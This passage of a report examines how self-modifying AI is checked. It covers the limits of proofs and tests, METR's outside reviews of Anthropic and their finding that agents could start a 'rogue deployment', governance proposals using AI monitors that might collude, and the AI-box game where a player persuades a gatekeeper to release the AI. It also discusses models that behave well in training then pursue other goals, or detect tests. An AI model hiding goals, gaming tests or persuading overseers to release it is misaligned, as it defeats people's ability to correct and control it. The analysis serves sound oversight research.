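A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do, but not that the specification is right. The policy for packet filters mainly restricted which parts of memory a filter could read or change, so a filter could have obeyed it and still selected the wrong messages.

Harm is especially hard to specify. Alfonseca and colleagues treated it as a single, explicit action for their proof, and Pérez-Acle warned that a forbidden operation "is a specified event, not a model of harm". For example, a message may be useful or fraudulent depending on its content and recipient. A policy that forbids all messages is easy to check but rules out a lot of useful work, and nobody knows how to write a policy that forbids only harmful messages.

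A proof also depends on a simplified description of the computer. Necula and Lee left out details such as timing and the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) because these details didn't matter for packet filters. A complete description would have been very complex and probably hard to trust. But Lampson's covert channels can use these details. Pérez-Acle's secrecy rule also leaves out timing, so a program could satisfy it and still reveal a secret through its response time. An inspector who wants to rule this out needs a more detailed description, which could contain more mistakes.

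Pérez-Acle suggested writing rules about what a program visibly does, since a short record can confirm it. For example, a rule might require the program to call an auditing routine before it writes anything. This is good advice for making rules checkable, but the new rule may be only a substitute for the one that developers care about. If the aim is to prevent leaks, someone still has to make sure that the auditing routine recognises a leak.

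### How much testing can find

Most self-modifying systems rely on tests, which can't work on every program but may work well on ordinary ones. To see how well, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran them for limited times. The error rates exclude programs that the available methods couldn't classify. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe.

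An eight-step test caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Most of the unsafe programs misbehaved early, typically between the second and sixth step.

These results are encouraging for accidental faults, provided that tests get longer as programs do, but much less so for faults that appear late. The program based on Goldbach's conjecture passed every test up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square number is below one million, failed at step 1,001, so it would have passed a test of 1,000 steps.

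Each round of self-modification keeps the versions that pass the tests, so any remaining faults are more likely than those in a random program to be ones the tests can't catch. Some models can also detect when people are testing them, which makes good results even less informative.

Reading a program can catch some of what testing misses. An inspector who read the Goldbach program would see the forbidden command at once and could reject the program without knowing anything about prime numbers. Methods that relied on solid evidence settled the safety question for 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and were never wrong. These methods included looking for the forbidden command and showing that a run had begun to repeat itself. They worked less well for secrecy, settling 42.6% of the cases with a known answer.

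In this simple language, a program can't use a command that doesn't appear in its text. In languages such as Python, a program can build a command from pieces and then run it, so the command's absence from the text proves little. Inspectors could reject any program that uses this feature. But many self-modifying systems improve themselves by writing and running new code, so developers would have to move that ability into a separate, protected program that the system can call but not change.

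AI reviewers can read far more code than people can, but they are still automatic gates, with the limits that Moser and colleagues described. Several reviewers can also miss the same error, as the Infinity Machine's checks all missed the reversed scoring scale. A reviewer built from the same model as the system may be particularly likely to miss what the system missed, so inspectors have good reason to use a different model as well.

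### How small errors build up

Even a low error rate adds up when a system changes many times. Suppose one batch of changes in ten contains a serious fault and inspectors catch 90% of these faults. Each batch then has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that they miss. The chance that at least one has got through is about 11% after 12 batches and about 63% after 100.

This calculation assumes that the batches are independent, which real ones aren't. Inspectors may find an old fault while looking at something else, which would lower the figure. But a fault in the logs or the tests could make later faults harder to find.

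Performance can also get worse without any single faulty approval. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of versions in which every update raises the test score and lowers the real one. The test counts only the tasks that a version solves within a time limit. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Updates accepted | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too late to count | Not solved | Really solved |
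|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and loses another. The gate's score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve falls by half. This happens without any deception by the system, and every decision the gate makes is correct by its own measure.

Comparing the latest version with the original on the same test would not reveal the problem, because the original scores zero. Moser and colleagues recommended that developers occasionally repeat the tests with a longer time limit, which would show the lost solutions. They did not work out how quickly performance could decline if the system adapted to the schedule of the longer tests. Running these tests at unpredictable times, as Wheeler recommended for checking compilers, would make it harder for the system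 to adapt.

The example is artificial, but the mismatch between scores and real progress also appears in working systems. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

Formal proofs deal with part of this problem. If every version needs a complete proof that it obeys the policy, small violations can't build up, because the hundredth version has to meet the same standard as the first. But anything the policy leaves out can still get worse from one version to the next.

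### Behaviour stored in weights

Proofs and code review work on readable instructions, so they can show an inspector what a program will do only up to the point where the scaffold calls the model. Suppose a scaffold prompts the model to decide whether to send a file, and sends it if the output is "yes." An inspector can understand this instruction fully without knowing when the model will output "yes."

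The inspector can still establish useful limits on what the program can do by assuming that the model might output anything. If the scaffold can send files only to one approved folder, whatever the model outputs, then no change to the weights can send them anywhere else. Proof-carrying code could provide this kind of guarantee. It would limit where the model's outputs take effect but would not show that they were good, and a harmful file could still end up in the approved folder.

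In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues pointed out that a standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and always finishes. If the input has *L* bits, an inspector could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs and judge every output. Rice's theorem is therefore not the main obstacle to checking the weights themselves.

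Any large model has too many possible inputs for inspectors to test them all. An input of 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, has roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues suggested a more practical method, which divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple, regular way and examines each region. This needs fewer checks, but a large language model would probably still have far too many regions to examine.

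Checking single answers would not be enough for an agent. When a scaffold calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, the combined system may never stop, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues therefore wanted a built-in limit that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. Such a limit makes questions about the system's behaviour answerable in principle, though it doesn't make the system safe.

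Melo and colleagues also proposed checking outputs while the system runs. A separate program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that always finishes, and it doesn't require understanding the weights. However, safety then depends entirely on the judging program, and they expected that defining what it should accept would be the main difficulty in practice.

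Interpretability researchers try to understand the weights more directly. They look for patterns of activity inside a network that match recognisable concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. This can explain some of a model's answers and may reveal a mechanism that tests have missed. But the explanations are partial and apply only to the parts of the network and the inputs that researchers have studied. No current method gives inspectors a complete account of what a large model will do.

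Inspectors who find a pattern that makes a model behave differently when a certain phrase appears have good grounds to reject the new version, but finding nothing doesn't establish that the model is safe, because the pattern may be somewhere they didn't look. Pérez-Acle found a similar imbalance for forbidden actions. The most important case here is one Melo and colleagues described, in which a model does what its developers want throughout training and then pursues a different goal in use. Such a model's training record would look normal, so the evidence would have to come from the weights.

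Retraining also makes inspection harder, because some of the patterns that inspectors identified in the last version may no longer mean the same thing. Inspectors would have to repeat much of their work at every stop that followed a training run. Developers who want useful inspections therefore have a good reason to keep the weights fixed for as long as they can.

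## Periodic review by outsiders

A company's own inspectors know the system well, but they share the company's deadlines and often its assumptions, and the public must rely on the company to report what they found. Outside reviewers are more independent of the decision, have experience of other companies' systems, and can publish what they learn. The value of their review depends on what the company shows them, how often they come, who pays them, what they may publish and whether they can stop anything.

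METR's reviews of Anthropic are the fullest public example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examines Anthropic's evidence and arguments about risk but not each change to the code, so it provides only part of the outside review in the development cycle.

### What outsiders have caught

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that can matter in a small survey. METR also objected that the sample was too small, that the response options were too coarse, and that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

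METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not automate research in the key fields. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the intermediate case in which AI speeds up AI research considerably while people still take part, which is the current situation at the leading laboratories.

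Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model activity, for break-ins by Claude, but the search left out some transcripts. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident besides the three already known.

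Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing its own model family's records.

Outsiders have also attacked the monitoring that inspectors rely on. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March 2026. In October, METR reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing.

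Reviewers who visit several companies can see whether a problem is common to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Nobody could have checked this by testing only publicly available models.

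### Anthropic's argument that risk was low

Anthropic's next report came out on August 14, 2026, and covered the period to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers don't want). Anthropic had called this risk very low in February and now called it low. The company also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it used internally and did not plan to sell.

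Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument about misalignment from eight claims. Six of them concern how likely misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
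4. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed because it appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment.

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

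The sixth claim is noticeably weaker than the fifth, so for the worst kind of misalignment, the argument depends heavily on the third claim, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supported the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, details of how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It thought two of these made hidden misalignment unlikely and the other two made it only somewhat unlikely.

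Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Such an error could weaken both the test results and the reassuring record of earlier models, because that record also comes partly from tests.

The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find mistakes in such a document, but its opinion cannot replace an independent one on whether models like it are safe.

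### Why METR agreed, and why it had doubts

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, and those changes did not alter any conclusions.

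The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

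Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. This doubt makes a favourable result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a set of methods gave a "low risk" verdict for 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. That verdict would multiply the odds that a model is safe by only about 1.6. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a verdict can be correct even when the methods used to reach it provide little evidence.

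An argument that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited can also become wrong within months, even if the safeguards stay the same, because the model has improved. This makes it a poor basis for letting a system modify itself, since most modifications are meant to make the system more capable.

METR published a second review on November 5, with much better access than it had for the first. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems take over AI research. METR again agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

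| | Review of October 20 | Review of November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated research and development |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Anything, including the whole review | Any non-public information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Some information, with the important removals described in the text |
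| Main disagreement | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

The disagreement about the threshold matters because an early warning is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low. The company set the threshold, had updated it in the same report, and judged whether its models had reached it. An outside opinion that the models might have reached it came 113 days after the date in question.

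### Access, redactions and the power to stop

The better access came from a change in Anthropic's policy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

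Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. The company can't veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can, however, require them to leave out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access alone is not enough and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

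METR's first large study under closer access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent removal, but outsiders still can't check most of the reasoning. That is a particular problem here because METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

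Cotra (2026) had warned against this a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was writing in a personal capacity. The paper argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so reviewers should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate. Publication would also help people judge the reviewers, because a reviewer who gives only a verdict could be careless or too friendly without anyone noticing.

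Cotra accepted that evaluators will always have to leave something out, and gave the prompts from METR's own investigation as an example. The principle is still right, because a bare verdict of "low risk" would have left out the most useful part of METR's October review, the reason for the verdict.

Some critics think better access can't solve the main problem. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they audited someone they had lived with or dated.

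The objection about authority seems the strongest of the three. More staff and stricter conflict rules would address much of the other two, but they would not let a reviewer halt anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic itself chose to let METR in and could presumably end the arrangement.

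Money can also compromise a reviewer, because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing any one company's goodwill should not threaten its finances, though it still needs that goodwill for access.

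Reviewers' findings also have less force if the company has not promised to act on them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also complained that a second, weaker framework contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That may be reasonable for a company whose methods are still changing, but it means even a very critical review need not delay anything.

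In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Unlike METR's reviews, this internal check was able to stop a release, because the people who ran it worked for the organisation that made the decision.

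This case is evidence that insiders can deliver bad news too. It is weaker evidence that internal checks are enough, since the public can't tell how many other models should have failed. Shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research, the use that matters most for self-improvement.

### What laws and agreements require

Most rules for AI were developed for products. A system that rewrites itself on an isolated cluster may never become a product, so a duty that begins with a public release could never apply to it.

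The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know what standards to audit against. Those standards could easily cover systems that a company never releases, depending on their wording.

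California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, already covers developers' internal use of their AI models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

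SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Legislators dropped a proposed audit requirement before passing the bill. Developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and when they release a new model, they have to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the act gives no reviewer the power to halt a training run.

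The European Union took nearly the opposite approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that sign agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for evaluators early enough and can't find any. The code lists self-improvement as one possible source of a loss of control.

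The European duties apply to models on the EU market. The code can also apply before a model's release, because it asks for lighter evaluations during development, at trigger points the company defines in advance. But the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, exclude a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A research system that never leaves the laboratory could fit this description.

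In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and put its own evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would be well placed to see systems that a company never releases. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, three times as long as the gap between Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026.

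| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside review | Systems used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |
| SB 53 | In force in California | Developers must describe any use of third parties | Covered by risk assessments and summaries sent to the state |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Largely outside its scope unless the company plans to put the model on the market |
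| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Probably covered |

Only one law in force clearly covers internal systems, and it does not require outside review. The European code asks for outside review, but mainly for systems on the market. A developer that ran a self-modifying system only for its own research could comply with both without any outsider examining the system.

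### Proposals aimed at self-improvement

A few researchers have proposed rules for the improvement process itself. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues started from a red line that an international group of scientists had drawn the year before. No AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. They pointed out that nobody had worked out what would count as meaningful approval, and proposed four minimum safeguards for companies where AI agents do or greatly accelerate much of the development work:

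1. Developers keep a thorough understanding of the safety-critical details of how they train, test and check their systems, even as AI takes over these tasks.
2. They use tools that can detect serious misuse of computing power by their own AI agents, such as an unauthorised training run.
3. They quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from automated research.
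4. They secure their software well enough to prevent theft by people or AI systems once rapid improvement to a dangerous level becomes possible.

The first safeguard gives a useful test of approval, because a signature on the next model means very little if nobody at the company can explain how the last model's safety tests worked. The third brings in an outsider, the government, but only to receive information about risks the developer has already recognised. It wouldn't help with a risk the developer had missed.

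A later proposal, *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), gives outsiders a much larger role. It describes a structure for governing recursive self-improvement inside a company. The research model would work in a sandbox and act on the world only through a single gateway, which would be ordinary infrastructure, not another AI model. The gateway would allow only operations that people had approved in advance, record every action and be able to stop any action immediately.

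Before each project, human researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work could then go ahead at full speed. The model would need to justify in writing, and people would need to approve, any change that is hard to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training process or to the tests that would judge it. A person would always need to approve creating or promoting a successor.

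Two AI monitors would watch the research model. The first, from the same company, would check every action beforehand. Ginns and colleagues expected that only a model of similar ability could keep up, but recognised that such a monitor might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. A second monitor, from a different company, would therefore have to approve every non-routine action and check a sample of the routine ones. It would report to an independent review panel, which could go directly to a government body without consulting the company's board.

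The second monitor could be difficult to arrange. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might have helped rival developers, yet this proposal would have a rival's model read every important research decision. Ginns and colleagues acknowledged that the proposal would need either the companies' agreement or a law requiring it. A law seems more likely to work. The monitor would also have to run somewhere neither company could learn the other's secrets.

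In a paper exercise, the structure would have stopped three of five hypothetical incidents before they took effect. Each incident was based on behaviour that researchers had seen in real experiments. That is a fair start for a design that nobody has built, but a paper exercise can't show how often the monitors would miss something or raise a false alarm.

The two proposals differ most in whom they trust. Clymer and colleagues mainly ask developers to understand and control their own work. Ginns and colleagues assume that a developer under pressure might not do this, so they keep some of the records and decisions outside the company. The four minimum safeguards would be much easier to adopt now. Several would be needed in any case, because outside reviewers can't assess tests that the developer doesn't understand.

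### Reviews and the pace of change

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports appeared in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. The longest gap between reviews was 165 days. The process was slower than the publication dates suggest, because the October 2026 review covered the models as of July 15 and came out 97 days later. By then METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

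At the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of 80 new agents in about two weeks, a system that changes in small steps would have produced about 550 versions in the 97 days between the cut-off date and the review. Any conclusion about a particular version would have been badly out of date.

Companies' own figures suggest that research is also changing quickly. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing, as Infobae reported, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Ginns and colleagues cite an earlier figure of more than 80%, up from low single digits in early 2025. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Outside reviewers who hoped to read the code would need to speed up at a similar rate, and would probably need AI to do it.

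The amount of code is a poor measure of research because AI can produce a lot of code that adds little. Anthropic has also estimated that AI, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Anthropic's two risk reports date from the same two months, so if the estimate is roughly right, AI-led work grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of the total between one report and the next.

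Ginns and colleagues summarise an outside assessment from November, in which METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at around twice their historical rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown.

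If progress has doubled in speed, a review every six months has as much change to cover as a yearly review used to. The 113 days between the cut-off date and METR's November review would correspond to about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to real progress, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret the evidence. But if progress has sped up at all, keeping the same interval means more change between reviews.

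OpenAI also reported that the work its agents did, measured in workdays per researcher, rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. This means that far more happens between two visits by a reviewer. Research did not necessarily become eleven times as fast, because a workday of agent activity may achieve much less than a researcher's day.

The argument that periodic review is too slow is therefore strong when the review is meant to approve versions, but weaker when it is meant to examine how the company makes decisions. A biased survey, a poorly chosen threshold or a gap in monitoring can last through many versions of a model, and METR found problems of all these kinds. METR has moved towards assessing a whole company at intervals instead of judging one model at each release, which seems sensible for companies that use their best models internally long before selling them. Periodic review still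 needs a faster check alongside it to catch sudden changes in the system.

### Faster forms of outside review

One option is to require developers to call in reviewers at specific points, such as before a new training run, after a large jump in test scores, or when a system gains permission to change its own evaluation. Yudkowsky's counter used a similar trigger to halt a system, and the EU code uses trigger points for evaluations during development. Triggers have the advantage of adjusting to the pace of change, so a company that makes ten times as many important changes has to call the reviewers ten times as often.

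But a trigger works only if someone can measure the condition and is willing to report it. METR's doubt about whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's threshold shows that reasonable people can disagree even with a great deal of evidence. The measurements may also be getting less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Triggers based on plain facts, such as the start of a training run or a change to the test code, are easier to check than triggers based on capability.

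Another option is for reviewers to stay at the company permanently. METR's staff at Anthropic can look into a problem when it appears instead of asking for documents months later, and they can notice things the company would not have thought to report. METR admitted after its 2025 pilot review that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, but reviewers with an employee's access are harder to mislead than reviewers who are sent a file.

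Continuous access also has weaknesses. Six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they have to choose which to read or use AI to help. Reviewers who share an office with the staff they review may also come to see things as the staff do, which would make Gyges's objection about independence more serious over time. Moving reviewers between companies might reduce this problem, but each new team would need time to learn the systems. Continuous access also doesn't shorten the public's wait if the company has to check every document for secrets before publication.

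Neither option gives a reviewer time to finish before the system changes again. That requires a pause. In the proposal by Ginns and colleagues, any of the monitoring systems could freeze a run on its own within moments, but only a person from the external panel could lift the freeze. The company would then have to wait for the outside reviewers, who usually have to catch up with the company.

The disruption would depend largely on false alarms. If three monitors each raised a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of one another, work would stop unnecessarily about once every 34 days. A company could tolerate that if a panel member were available at any hour to investigate, but would find it very hard to accept if each freeze lasted two weeks. The panel would also need enough expertise to tell a false alarm from a real one, or it would start lifting freezes by habit.

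OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company can stop some of its training for days or weeks, but OpenAI decided when to stop and restart both times. Because companies compete, an enforced pause would be much easier to defend if it applied to all the leading developers under the same conditions. No current agreement or law provides for this.

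## Influence on inspectors and through outputs

A pause gives reviewers time to examine a self-modifying system, but everything they examine comes from the system itself. Even with a perfect air gap, the system can influence its inspectors through its answers, its reports and the way it writes code. It can also affect the outside world through the results they approve and use. Developers can't close either route completely, because they would gain nothing from a system that nobody examined and whose results nobody used.

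### The AI-box experiment

The best-known test of influence on inspectors is a role-playing game from 2002. People kept telling Yudkowsky that developers could seal an AI in isolated hardware and talk to it until they were convinced it was safe. He replied that an AI much more intelligent than people would persuade the developers to release it. When some people said nothing could change their minds, he offered to play the AI.

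The AI player and a "gatekeeper" talk privately by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily agrees to release the AI. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, in which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time.

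| Game | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper | Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed | Release |
| July 2002, with David McFadzean as gatekeeper | Yudkowsky would pay $20 if he failed | Release |
| Three later games | Gatekeepers offered thousands of dollars if he succeeded | One release, then two refusals |

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had used no special trick, and that he stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

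Others have repeated the game with mixed results. In September 2013, Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, under stricter rules requiring the gatekeeper to read and consider every argument. Tuxedage had lost a game that January and lost two more later in September. At the time, Tuxedage knew of only one other person besides Yudkowsky who had won as the AI, and called such wins "the exception rather than the norm". *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* later described another game in which the gatekeeper released the AI.

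This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called it "strictly anecdotal". Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases out of five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But he chose the first ones because they supported boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded. The secrecy rule was meant to stop sceptics from reading a transcript and saying that the argument wouldn't have worked on them, but it also prevents anyone from judging whether the argument would work on a trained inspector. One forum reader did see the log of Tuxedage's win as the AI and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

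The stakes probably mattered too. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game later wrote that they had set out to be indifferent to the money, and that they still supported boxing. A real inspector would have much more to lose. But a real AI might be more persuasive than any human player, and it could offer things of value outside a game.

The rules also differ from the development cycle in ways that make the gatekeeper's job harder. A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI and can't consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can immediately declare that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the inspection finds. Copying code to a separate machine is meant to prevent an AI from controlling an inspection this way. In Tuxedage's game, the gatekeeper decided after some thought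 that releasing the AI had been a mistake, which suggests that a compulsory delay between a conversation and a decision would be useful.

The rules make the gatekeeper's job easier in one respect, because the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper or by handing over a design that a real AI could use to escape. The game therefore tests only open persuasion, not influence through outputs. It does show that a person's confidence that they can't be persuaded is a poor reason to put them in charge of a containment system.

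### How persuasive current systems are

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion with many more people. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz, and the model was more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with human experts across 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

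In most of these conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic. All the expert groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, chose the proposals and prepared for about eight hours.

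| Human persuaders | Average change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place did not significantly improve their results. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. This figure is more relevant to inspectors, because they have to approve or reject a change.

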